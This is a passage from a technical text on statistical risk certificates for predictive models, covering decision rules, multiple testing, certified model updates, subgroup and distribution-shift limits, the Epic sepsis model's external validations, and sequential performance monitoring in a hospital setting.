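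A manager who reads the 32% certificate as the expected error rate will plan for 32 mistakes per 100 patients when there will be about 12. The same misreading distorts comparisons between networks. If one vendor reports a certificate of 9% and another reports 8% errors on a test, the first vendor's network may well be better, since the 9% is an upper limit and the 8% is an estimate.

The best protection is to print an estimate of the error rate, with upper and lower limits, next to the certificate. The report should also include the lowest certificate the method could have produced with the same amount of data. For example, the vendor could write: "The network was wrong on 120 of 1,000 fresh scans, or 12%. Its training-data certificate is 32%. A network with no training errors would have received 28%." The 28% figure shows that most of the certificate comes from the method and the size of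 the data set. This minimum matters even more when the vendor can't supply fresh test results, because it is then the only sign of how loose the certificate might be.

The estimate for an excess-risk certificate should include the total error as well as the excess risk. Otherwise a reader may mistake an excess risk of 0.02 for an error rate of 2%.

### Mistaking "certified" for "safe"

The word "certified" can also mislead, because it suggests that someone has judged the network fit for use, while a certificate only limits one kind of average loss. Suppose 4% of the hospital's patients have the disease and a network has a certified error rate of at most 5%. A rule that calls everyone healthy is wrong on only 4% of patients, so it could receive the same certificate while missing every person who is ill. A tighter certificate wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still limit the overall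 error rate rather than the share of ill patients who are missed.

The certificate should state which loss it limits and which population it covers, with separate limits for missed cases and false alarms. It should also give the results of the hospital's current practice and of a trivial rule, such as calling everyone healthy. If the trivial rule has a 4% error rate, a certified error limit of 5% doesn't show that the model is any better. The certificate should also list the conditions behind the guarantee and note which ones somebody has checked. If the vendor assumed that the patients were independent but never looked for repeat scans, the reader should know that before relying on the stated 95% confidence.

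## Acting on a bound that may be wrong

If a network has a certificate of 9.2% at δ = 0.05, the 95% describes the procedure that produced the certificate and is not the probability that this network's error rate is below 9.2%. Once the hospital has the certificate, the bound is either right or wrong, and the hospital can't tell which.

### Why low certificates deserve suspicion

Suppose a procedure ignores the data and outputs an error bound of 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound of 1 is always correct and the procedure is valid at δ = 0.05 for every network. But a hospital that adopts only networks with low certificates will act only when the bound is 0, which is wrong for any network that ever makes a mistake.

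Real procedures are better than this, but they have the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 networks are on the market, of which 100 have an error rate of 10% and 900 have one just above 20%. The hospital adopts any network with a certificate of 20% or less. If δ is 5%, up to 45 of the 900 can pass by mistake. If the method is tight enough to pass 80 of the good networks, then up to 45 of the 125 adopted networks, or 36%, fall short of the standard. With a looser method that has the same δ but passes only 20 good networks, the share can reach 69%.

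The hospital can't calculate these shares unless it knows how many of the networks on the market are good. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) therefore state in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that their 95% guarantee is neither the probability that a particular model is safe nor a bound that applies to the models that pass.

### A rule for a hospital with a fallback

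Although δ doesn't show how far to trust one certificate, it does limit the average harm from a rule for acting on certificates. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, study someone who can either follow an analyst's recommendation, whose loss L is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, or take a default action with a known loss C. The analyst supplies a certificate U that is at least L with probability 1 − α, where α is their name for δ. The rule is to follow the recommendation only if U is at most C. Then

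expected loss ≤ C + α(1 − C)

To prove this, compare the rule with always taking the default.

- If U is above C, the decision-maker takes the default, so there is no difference.
- If U is at most C and the certificate is right, then L ≤ U ≤ C, so the recommendation costs no more than the default.
- If U is at most C and the certificate is wrong, the recommendation can cost up to 1 − C more. This happens with probability at most α.

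For the hospital, L is the network's risk, R(f), and C is the error rate of its doctors without the network. With C = 0.20 and α = 0.05, the expected error rate is at most 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.24, however bad the network is. The expectation is over all the data sets the hospital might have drawn, so the bound applies to the rule as evaluated before the certificate arrives.

The procedure that ignores the data reaches this limit if the network is always wrong. The hospital keeps its doctors 95% of the time and uses the network the other 5%, so its average error rate is 24%.

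A held-out test is far safer than the general formula suggests, because it is very unlikely to pass a network much worse than the doctors. With 10,000 scans and Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 points, a network passes only if its observed error rate is 18.8% or less. A network with a true error rate of 25% has less than a 1 in 10³³ chance of passing. One only slightly worse than the doctors passes more often but adds few errors. Whatever the network's true error rate, the rule's expected error rate exceeds the doctors' 20% by less than 0.004 percentage points. The extra 4 points in the general formula matter when nobody knows how badly a certificate can fail.

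The rule also requires a value for C, measured with the same loss and on the same population as the certificate. If the doctors' 20% error rate comes from 1,000 past cases, it is uncertain too. The hospital could split the 5% equally between the two uncertainties and compare a 97.5% certificate with 17.6%, the 97.5% lower limit on the doctors' error rate.

### When the threshold is the best rule

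The bound shows that the threshold rule is fairly safe, but another rule might do better. In the first version of their paper, Andrews and Chen proved that the threshold is optimal for someone who commits to accepting some certificates and can tolerate no further worst-case risk. In the October 2026 version, they no longer assume this commitment, and their answer is more complicated.

The decision-maker now weighs both the loss she expects given her own beliefs and the highest expected loss in any situation where the certificate is valid. She expects higher losses when certificates are higher. She also believes that a recommendation with a certificate of exactly C is better than the default, since certificates tend to be too high. Her rule may depend on the certificate but not on which action the analyst recommends.

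Under these conditions, one option is never to adopt. Otherwise, the best rule is to adopt whenever U is at most C, and possibly to adopt with some probability when U is a little higher. For example, a hospital with C = 0.20 may believe that networks with certificates below 0.30 beat its doctors on average. Depending on how much weight it gives the worst case, its best rule could be to adopt every network with a certificate up to 0.22, half of those at 0.24, a quarter of those at 0.28 and none from 0.30 upwards. The more weight it gives the worst case, the closer its best rule is to the plain threshold of 0.20.

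Never adopting can be best because even the threshold rule can, in the worst case, lose α(1 − C), or 4 points, more than the default. If the hospital gives its beliefs and the worst case equal weight, the threshold rule is better than never adopting only if the hospital expects it to reduce the loss by more than 4 points on average. With α = 0.0005, the expected reduction only has to exceed 0.04 points.

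### Worst-case choice over a confidence set

Certificates are closely related to confidence sets, sets of possible states of the world that contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α. A cautious decision-maker can find each action's worst-case loss over the set and choose the action with the lowest one. That worst-case loss is a certificate, because the action's true loss can exceed it only if the set does not contain the true state.

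Andrews and Chen prove that the reverse is essentially true. For any certified recommendation, the states in which its loss would be no higher than its certificate form a confidence set. Worst-case choice over that set gives a certificate at least as low, up to an arbitrarily small error. Analysts therefore lose essentially nothing by using only this method.

Worst-case choice can favour a different action from the one that looks best. Suppose network A was wrong on 8% of 10,000 scans and network B on 7% of 200. Hoeffding's formula gives upper limits on their error rates of 9.4% for A and 16.6% for B, with 95% probability that both limits hold, so a cautious hospital buys A. Andrews and Chen give a real example from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' preferences. After an adjustment for price, GLM 5.3 had the highest estimated score among the openly available models.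 But its score was much more uncertain than Mimo 2.5's, so worst-case choice picked Mimo 2.5 and gave a tighter guarantee than methods that had to certify the apparent winner.

### Insurance as a test of honesty

The decision-maker may not be able to check the analyst's mathematics. Andrews and Chen point out that if the loss is in money, the analyst could sell insurance instead. Each policy costs α dollars and pays 1 dollar if the true loss exceeds the certificate. A valid certificate is too low with probability at most α, so an honest analyst doesn't lose money on average. An analyst whose certificates fail 20% of the time would lose an average of 15 cents on each policy sold at 5 cents.

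The hospital has to buy its policies before anyone sees the data. Otherwise it could wait for a suspiciously low certificate and buy only then. With the procedure that ignores the data, every policy bought after seeing a certificate of 0 would pay out. Settling claims is also difficult in practice, because someone has to establish the network's true risk, which takes a large test on new patients. A hospital that could run such a test beforehand would have little need for the certificate.

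### Losses without an upper limit

The proof of the threshold rule assumes that no loss exceeds 1. If the loss is the cost of a lawsuit, it may have no ceiling. Suppose the default costs $10,000 and a wrong certificate could cost $10 million. The 5% failure probability then allows an expected loss of about $500,000.

For such cases Andrews and Chen use what they call an E-certificate, a number U for which the expected value of L/U is at most 1. If the decision-maker again follows the recommendation only when U is at most C, the expected loss is at most 2C, or $20,000 here. When she follows the recommendation, the loss is L = (L/U) × U, which is at most (L/U) × C. When she doesn't, the loss is C. In both cases the loss is at most (L/U + 1) × C, and the expected value of L/U + 1 is at most 2.

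E-certificates come from e-values, which work like bets. For each possible state of the world, the analyst designs a bet that costs $1 and pays back at most $1 on average if that state is true. A large payout is therefore evidence against the state. The analyst divides the loss in each state by the payout of the bet against it, so that implausible states count for less. The analyst then chooses the action whose largest adjusted loss across the states is smallest.

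An E-certificate can look tighter than it is. Andrews and Chen bound how far a model chosen from the 394 on Arena might fall short of the best one. The 95% certificate is 20.45 points on Arena's scale, and the E-certificate is 7.29. But the shortfall can exceed 20 times the E-certificate with probability up to 5%, so the 95% limit implied by the E-certificate is about 146 points.

### Adding the irreducible risk

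A certificate on excess risk can't be compared directly with C, because C is a total error rate. The hospital first has to add an upper limit on R(f*) to the vendor's 0.02. If R(f*) is at most 15%, the network errs on at most 17% of patients, compared with 20% for the doctors, and the hospital should adopt it. If R(f*) is 25%, the network errs on at least 25% of patients and the hospital should keep its doctors. R(f*) can exceed the doctors' error rate because they know each patient's history and f* uses only the scan. A hospital that compared 0.02 with 0.20 would adopt the network in both cases.

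The excess-risk certificate is useful by itself in one situation, when the current method also uses only the scan. That method's error rate, C, can't be below R(f*), so R(f) is at most C + 0.02, and switching to the network raises the error rate by at most 2 points. The certificate still can't show that the switch would lower it.

### The expected-utility objection

Under expected-utility theory, the hospital should instead assign a probability to every error rate the network might have, calculate the average error rate and adopt the network if this is below 20%. An upper limit is only one feature of that distribution. Andrews and Chen acknowledge this problem at the start of their paper, where they follow the economist Charles Manski in noting that optimal decisions in the classical theory rarely depend on the data through confidence intervals or tests.

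The two approaches can disagree about a promising network, such as one that makes 14 errors on 100 fresh scans. The exact 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 21%, so a hospital with C = 0.20 keeps its doctors. If the hospital had considered all error rates equally likely before the test, it would expect an error rate of 14.7% and put the chance that the network is worse than the doctors at only about 7%. By that estimate, keeping the doctors leads to about 5 more mistakes per 100 patients.

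Defenders of certificates reply that the hospital may have no defensible prior, meaning no probabilities to start from. Treating all error rates as equally likely makes a 90% error rate as plausible as a 10% one, which nobody believes about a commercial product. If the certificate is computed from training data, the hospital would also need to know how often good and bad networks receive a certificate of 21% to update its beliefs, and the theorem behind the certificate doesn't provide this. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities ambiguity. Andrews and Chen consider a decision-maker who faces ambiguity, has little capacity for data analysis and leaves that to someone else. The bound of C + α(1 − C) holds whatever her prior is, so people who disagree about the prior can all rely on it.

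This reply is only partly convincing, because ambiguity alone doesn't justify adopting anything. A hospital that cared only about the worst case would compare 24% with 20% and always keep its doctors. A certificate is useful to the hospital only if it believes the network will probably help, and that belief is a rough prior. Andrews and Chen's mixed criterion makes this prior explicit.

The dispute matters more in practice when the certificate is looser. With 10,000 held-out scans, the two approaches differ only on networks whose error rates are within one or two percentage points of the doctors'. But if the certificate is 20 points above the true error rate, they differ on most useful networks, and collecting more test cases helps more than settling the dispute.

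### Many certificates and the lowest one

Of 100 certificates at δ = 0.05, up to 5 will be too low on average. If each fails with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 99.4%. A hospital that buys the network with the lowest certificate can face a higher risk of failure than if it had picked at random, because luck in the test can also make a certificate low.

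Suppose 100 networks all have a true error rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own set of 10,000 scans. The best result will typically be about 9.25%. Its exact 95% upper limit is 9.7%, which is below the true rate. If every network's bound uses δ/100 instead of δ = 0.05, the limit rises to about 10.2%, which is above the true rate.

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the hospital-style standard they had set. When they released any candidate that passed a test at the 5% level, they released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Testing each candidate at the 0.05% level reduced this to 3.0%.

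The developer can avoid dividing δ in two ways. One is to choose a single candidate using separate data and certify only that one. The other is to fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The developer can then release a harmful model only if the first harmful one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

No correction for multiple testing is needed when a single network has to pass every test, such as one for missed cases and one for false alarms. A network that breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing both. The correction is needed when several candidates each get a chance to pass, so the hospital should also count the candidates that the vendor tested but didn't show.

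A certificate can still be useful after allowing for selection. On Arena, Andrews and Chen could certify with 95% probability that the true score of the top-ranked of the 394 models was higher than the estimated score of the fifth. They also reanalysed a Seattle programme that helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods with better prospects for children. Mogstad and colleagues couldn't confidently place any one of the area's 397 census tracts in the top third. But Andrews and Chen certify that the recommended tracts are on average at least 4.0 income percentiles better than where such families live now. This assumes that families spread evenly over the recommended tracts. If they could all end up in the worst 35% of those tracts, the certified gain is slightly negative.

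### The price of a smaller δ

A lower failure probability costs surprisingly little, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the square root of ln(1/δ):

| δ | Margin with 10,000 scans | Margin with 100 scans | Limit on expected loss if C = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 points | 12.2 points | 0.24 |
| 0.05% | 1.9 points | 19.5 points | 0.2004 |
| 1 in a million | 2.6 points | 26.3 points | 0.2000008 |

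Dividing the failure probability δ by 100, from 5% to 0.05%, raises the margin for 10,000 scans by only 0.7 points. The hospital would need about 25,000 scans to keep the margin at 1.2 points. With 100 scans, the same change raises the margin by 7 points, which may rule out a good network. The 5% level is mostly a convention, and a hospital with a large test set has little reason to accept it for an important decision.

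Some bounds grow faster as δ shrinks. The stability term in an early version of Hu and Simchi-Levi's work is proportional to 1/√δ, so dividing δ by 100 makes it ten times as large. Readers also have to check what δ means in each theorem. Hu and Simchi-Levi's guarantee for new inputs holds with probability 1 − 6δ, because it adds up the probabilities of several possible failures. For an overall failure probability of 5%, δ has to be about 0.83%.

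A small δ also doesn't mean that a certificate is good. The theorem Wainwright uses to limit the radius requires t to be at least 3, so its failure probability is at most 0.025%. But with 10,000 yes-or-no labels, its bound on the excess risk is at least 0.22, which is too large to be useful.

Lowering δ also does not protect against false assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the vendor trained the network on some of the test scans. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% lowers the total chance of a misleading certificate from about 6% to about 1%. Reducing δ further barely lowers that chance, so the hospital would do better to find out where the training data came from.

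### Replacing a model already in use

The obvious default for a hospital that already runs a network is to keep it. To decide whether to update, the hospital needs a certified upper limit on the change in risk, Δ = R(new) − R(current), but doesn't need to know how good either version is. The irreducible risk cancels out of Δ. The hospital should update only if the limit is zero or less.

If the new version is worse, the hospital adopts it with probability at most δ. Adopting it can't raise the error rate by more than the share of scans on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3% of scans and δ is 5%, the rule raises the expected error rate by at most 0.15 percentage points.

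*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same fact to reduce the number of labels needed. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so labels for those cases contain no information about Δ. Suppose the hospital obtains biopsy results for 100 randomly chosen scans on which the versions disagree, and the new version is right on 60. With 95% confidence, the old version is right on fewer than 49% of all such scans, so the new one is better. If the hospital instead labelled 10,000 scans without regard to disagreement, the estimated improvement would be 0.6 points. This is smaller than Hoeffding's margin for a difference, 2.4 points, so the 10,000 labels would not certify an improvement.

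Balachandran's method allows a small tolerance ε, such as 1 percentage point. It first compares the versions on unlabelled cases. If the proportion on which they disagree is below ε, after allowing for chance, the method certifies the update without labels. Otherwise it requires labels for a sample of the disagreements. The confidence limits hold at every moment, so the operator can check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are clear.

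Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 audits on 785 pairs of models, including language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The confidence limits missed the true difference in 0.02% of cases, far below the permitted 5%. The method certified 56% of harmless updates without labels, and audits that did need labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for uniform labelling. But the basic method saves nothing for squared loss, because a new version that slightly shifts every estimated probability disagrees with the old one on every scan.

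Developers sometimes release an update unless the data show that it is harmful, when they should require evidence that it is safe. Zhang, Wu and Qian compare the two rules for an update that lowers a score by 20 points, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. They calculate that the update has a 56% chance of release if the developer requires proof of harm to block it, and a 0.08% chance if the developer requires proof of safety to release it. Small tests make the first rule easier to pass and the second harder.

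Demanding proof can also block good updates. Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Further training raised its average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, yet the procedure kept the old version in all five runs. They required that accuracy fall by no more than 3 points on any digit, but had only about 36 test cases per digit. At δ = 0.05 the margin for 36 cases is 41 points, so no update could have passed.

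Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, report similar caution for models that adapt to new data while in use. On a forest-cover data set, their certificate rejected every update, including some that would have raised the error rate by up to 2.75 points. For image networks, the certificates were vacuous. Update certificates work best when the original and updated models rarely disagree or when labels are plentiful.

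Tolerances and failure probabilities add up over a series of updates, so both need an overall limit. With a tolerance of 1 point per month, a network could become 12 points worse in a year even if every certificate were right. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing each version with a fixed reference instead of its predecessor, or limiting the total tolerance. The hospital could keep the total failure probability within 5%, however many updates follow, by allowing update number t a failure probability of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). The Hoeffding margin for 10,000 labelled scans then grows from 2.7 points for the first update to 4.0 for the twelfth.

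Medical statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for gradual decline through a series of approved changes. In simulations of medical software, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error control. Policies with error control limited it and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the other policies approved. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that this protection holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is unlikely over years of hospital use.

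## Subgroups, individual cases and changed conditions

A certificate limits an average over one population. The average can be low while the network fails most patients in a small group, and it can rise when the population changes. Tightening the certificate only partly addresses these problems, and reducing δ doesn't address them.

### How bad a small group can be

Suppose a group makes up a share s of the hospital's patients. The overall risk is a weighted average:

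R(f) = s × (risk in the group) + (1 − s) × (risk for everyone else)

The last term can't be negative, so

risk in the group ≤ R(f)/s

A network that is wrong on 5% of all patients could be wrong on half of a group that makes up a tenth of them, if it makes no mistakes on anyone else. It could be wrong on everyone in a group that makes up 5% of patients or fewer. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up a tenth of patients, the hospital would need a certificate that the overall error rate is at most 0.5%.

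Excess risk follows the same rule because f* makes the best prediction for each input. It is therefore also the best predictor within each group, so no group's excess risk can be negative. The vendor's bound of 0.02 allows an excess risk of 0.2 in a group that makes up one tenth of patients. The network's estimates for those patients could be off by about 45 percentage points, since the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45.

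Testing the group separately gives a much better limit than dividing the overall certificate by the group's share, but it takes a lot of data. The table uses the hospital's 10,000 test scans, its overall certificate of 9.2% and Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05. The last column divides δ by ten so that the limits for ten groups hold simultaneously.

| Group's share | Test scans in the group | Limit from dividing 9.2% by the share | Margin if the hospital tests only this group | Margin if it tests ten groups |
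|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 18.4% | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 92% | 3.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 1% | 100 | none | 12.2 points | 16.3 points |

The hospital would need about 17,700 scans per group, or 177,000 in total, to give each of ten equal groups the same 1.2-point margin as the overall test. If a group made up only 1% of patients, the hospital would need about 1.8 million scans from randomly chosen patients to get that many from the group, so it would have to seek out the group's members.

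Combinations of characteristics are harder still. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex, smoking and diabetes, define 1,024 groups with about ten test scans each. With δ divided by 1,024, the exact upper limit on the network's error rate in a group would be 63% even if it made no mistakes on that group's ten scans.

### Why no certificate covers each patient

Patients would like to know how often the network is wrong about people exactly like them. Without assumptions about the population, no method can give a useful answer.

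Suppose no two patients ever have the same scan. A method uses the test data to give each new scan x an upper limit U(x) on the probability that the network is wrong about it. For every possible population and every scan, U(x) must be at least the true probability of error with probability 95%. Now compare two populations. In the first, the network has an 8% chance of being wrong on each scan. In the second, the network is always wrong on a hidden, randomly chosen 8% of all possible scans and never wrong on the rest.

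For a marked scan, U(x) must be 100% at least 95% of the time. The test data contain no information about whether a new scan has a mark, so the method must return 100% just as often for unmarked scans. The first population produces test data that look exactly the same, so the method must also return 100% for at least 95% of new scans there, although the true probability is 8%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for prediction intervals. Its example is a doctor who tells patients that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. Such statements can be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that, if the inputs vary continuously, an interval with a 95% guarantee for each individual must be infinitely long on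 average. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for the average outcome at a given input. Under squared loss, that average is f*, so the same limitation applies to individual guarantees on excess risk.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. A trivial method is to use intervals that miss fewer patients overall. If they miss at most 0.5% of all patients, they miss at most 5% of any group that makes up one tenth of the population, because 0.5% divided by one tenth is 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better. With Gaussian noise, the intervals in this example have to be at least 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

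The proof uses the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict, such as the tenth with the most extreme changes in blood pressure. In the original population, nobody can pick out these patients from their inputs alone. But a very long list of real patients drawn from it can be treated as a population of its own. Every input on the list is unique, so the inputs of the extreme patients define a group, and the guarantee has to cover 95% of them. A sample from a long enough list is practically indistinguishable from a sample of the original population, so the method must also cover 95% of the most extreme tenth there, which requires very wide intervals.

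### Guarantees for a limited list of groups

Useful guarantees are possible if the analyst restricts the groups. The simplest way is to choose a few in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and calibrate on each separately.

Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all sets of patients whose measurements lie within some distance of a given point. For each new patient, their method finds every group that contains the patient and has enough held-out cases, then uses the widest interval that any of those groups requires. They leave open how to compute this interval efficiently.

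How wide the intervals must be depends on the VC dimension of the family of groups. For groups defined by distance, this is the number of measurements plus one. The intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below sn/(ln n)², where s is the group's share of the population and n is the number of held-out cases. For groups of one tenth and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 12, so the method suits a few measurements such as age and blood values. Once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, the trivial solution is again essentially the best, at least for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee. With 10,000 cases, groups defined by distance between raw images of 142 by 142 pixels already have a VC dimension above this threshold.

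An analyst can also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Guarantees for individuals then become approximately right as the data grow, but the hospital cannot verify the assumption for each scan. The hospital is better off choosing groups before the test, for example by age, scanner and referring clinic, and collecting enough cases from each.

### Two corrections for a changed population

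If the hospital opens a clinic in another town, the network will serve patients whom the certificate does not cover. Two simple corrections extend the certificate to this new population.

The density ratio of a case is how many times as common it is in the new population as in the old. The new risk is the old population's average of the loss multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is never above W, then

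R_new(f) ≤ W × R_old(f)

The limit for subgroups is a special case, in which the new population consists only of the group and W is 1/s.

The other correction uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + TV

The risk grows most if every case that has become more common has a loss of 1 and every case that has become rarer has a loss of 0. It then grows by TV.

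Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients and 60% of the new clinic's patients are over 75, and patients in the same age group are otherwise alike at the two sites. The density ratio is 3 for the older patients and 0.5 for the younger ones, so the first correction multiplies the 9.2% certificate by 3, giving 27.6%. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the second correction adds 40 percentage points, giving 49.2%.

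The second correction is better when a small part of the population is entirely new. If 2% of patients now go through a scanner whose images are unlike any in the old data, W is infinite but TV is 0.02, so the second correction raises the limit to 11.2%.

When only the mix of scans changes, both corrections also work for excess risk under squared loss. The first raises the vendor's 0.02 to 0.06 at the clinic, and the second raises it to 0.04 with the new scanner. Neither correction applies to a fixed-design certificate, which covers only the training scans.

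### Why the corrections are hard to use

The largest density ratio depends on the rarest cases. If a condition affects 1 in 100,000 of the old patients and 1 in 1,000 of the new ones, its ratio is 100, but a sample of 10,000 old scans has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that guarantees based on reweighting usually become vacuous when the ratio has no upper limit, as happens whenever the new population contains cases that the old one lacked.

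Data can show that the total variation distance between the populations of old and new scans is large, but not that it is small. If a classifier can tell old scans from new ones with 60% accuracy on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.2. If every classifier tried fails, the distance may still be 1, because when no scan ever appears twice, two samples that look alike could come from populations with no scan in common.

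Unlabelled scans also can't show whether the same scan still indicates the same chance of disease. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a disease whose symptoms change because of mutations or partly effective vaccines. Such a change also alters f*, against which excess risk is measured. Suppose a certain scan used to indicate a 30% chance of disease and the network reports 30%. If the true chance rises to 60%, the network's excess risk on that scan rises from 0 to (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09, although neither the network nor the scan has changed.

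Excess risk can also fall while predictions get worse, so someone watching only the excess risk would see an improvement. If the network reports 40% for a scan with a true chance of 30%, its expected squared loss is 0.22 and its excess risk is 0.01. If the true chance rises to 40% and the network still reports 40%, its excess risk drops to zero but its expected loss rises to 0.24.

The guarantee of Hu and Simchi-Levi for new inputs assumes that the population and f* stay fixed, so it covers neither change.

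### What happened to a sepsis model

Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

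In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis.

Differences between the patient populations explain only part of this gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. The two AUCs therefore measure performance on different tasks, and adjusting the first for a new mix of patients would not have predicted the second.

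Later tests confirmed the weak average result and showed that performance varies widely between sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and got an AUC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

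Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It beat the first version everywhere, but the sites still differed:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
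|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital like Michigan's that used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, even though each site had already adjusted the model to its own patients. The table's figures also leave out a subgroup. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. At Michigan, they made up nearly a third of the patients with sepsis (last row). Wong and colleagues compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity,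 and found no major differences beyond those associated with the rate of sepsis.

### Changes over time

Small changes in hospital routine can worsen a model's predictions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a network that predicts death within two weeks. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test for heart failure, the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. Replacing another blood test with a more sensitive version produced no detectable shift. The network transferred well from teaching hospitals to community hospitals, but not in the other direction.

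In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization. None kept the performance it had shown in validation, although nobody had retrained the systems or changed their thresholds. Their stated probabilities often became unreliable before their ability to rank patients changed. This matters for a hospital that orders a biopsy whenever the estimated probability passes 10%, because its decisions depend on the probabilities themselves. Declines were more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. The study is observational, so the data problems may not have caused the declines.

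### A monitoring test, step by step

Nobody can predict every change, so the hospital can check regularly whether the network still meets its certified level. Repeating an ordinary test each month would raise too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses a separate batch of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a lower limit on the risk that holds at all times at once. Their test tracks the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all the cases since the network went into use. It works as follows:

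1. Before deployment, the hospital chooses a loss between fixed limits, a tolerance and a total false-alarm probability, such as 5%.
2. It computes an upper limit on the original risk from held-out cases, with a failure probability of 2.5%.
3. Whenever new labels arrive, it computes a lower limit on the running risk. The probability that this limit is ever too high, at any time, is at most 2.5%.
4. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 2 plus the tolerance.

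If the running risk has stayed within the tolerance, an alarm means that one of the two limits was wrong. The limits' failure probabilities add up to 5%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test assumes independent cases but allows the population to keep changing.

The hospital can also compare the lower limit directly with a fixed level, such as its certified 9.2%. The full 5% is then available for the lower limit. A simple version uses Hoeffding's margin for all the labels so far and, as for a series of updates, gives month t a failure probability of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). Suppose the hospital obtains 1,000 labels a month and finds that the network is consistently wrong on 12%:

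| Month | Labels so far | Margin | Lower limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.7% | no |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.5 points | 8.5% | no |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3.0 points | 9.0% | no |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.7 points | 9.3% | yes |

An error rate of 15% would raise the alarm in the first month. In general, the expected delay before detection depends inversely on the size of the rise, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that adapt to the variability of the losses. These limits are more precise than Hoeffding's and need fewer labels.

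The running average reacts slowly to late changes. If the network is wrong on 8% of patients for a year and then on 15%, the simple test takes eight months to detect the change, because the average still includes the first year's lower error rate. If a new test starts every month and any of them can raise the alarm, the one that starts when the error rate rises detects the change within a month.

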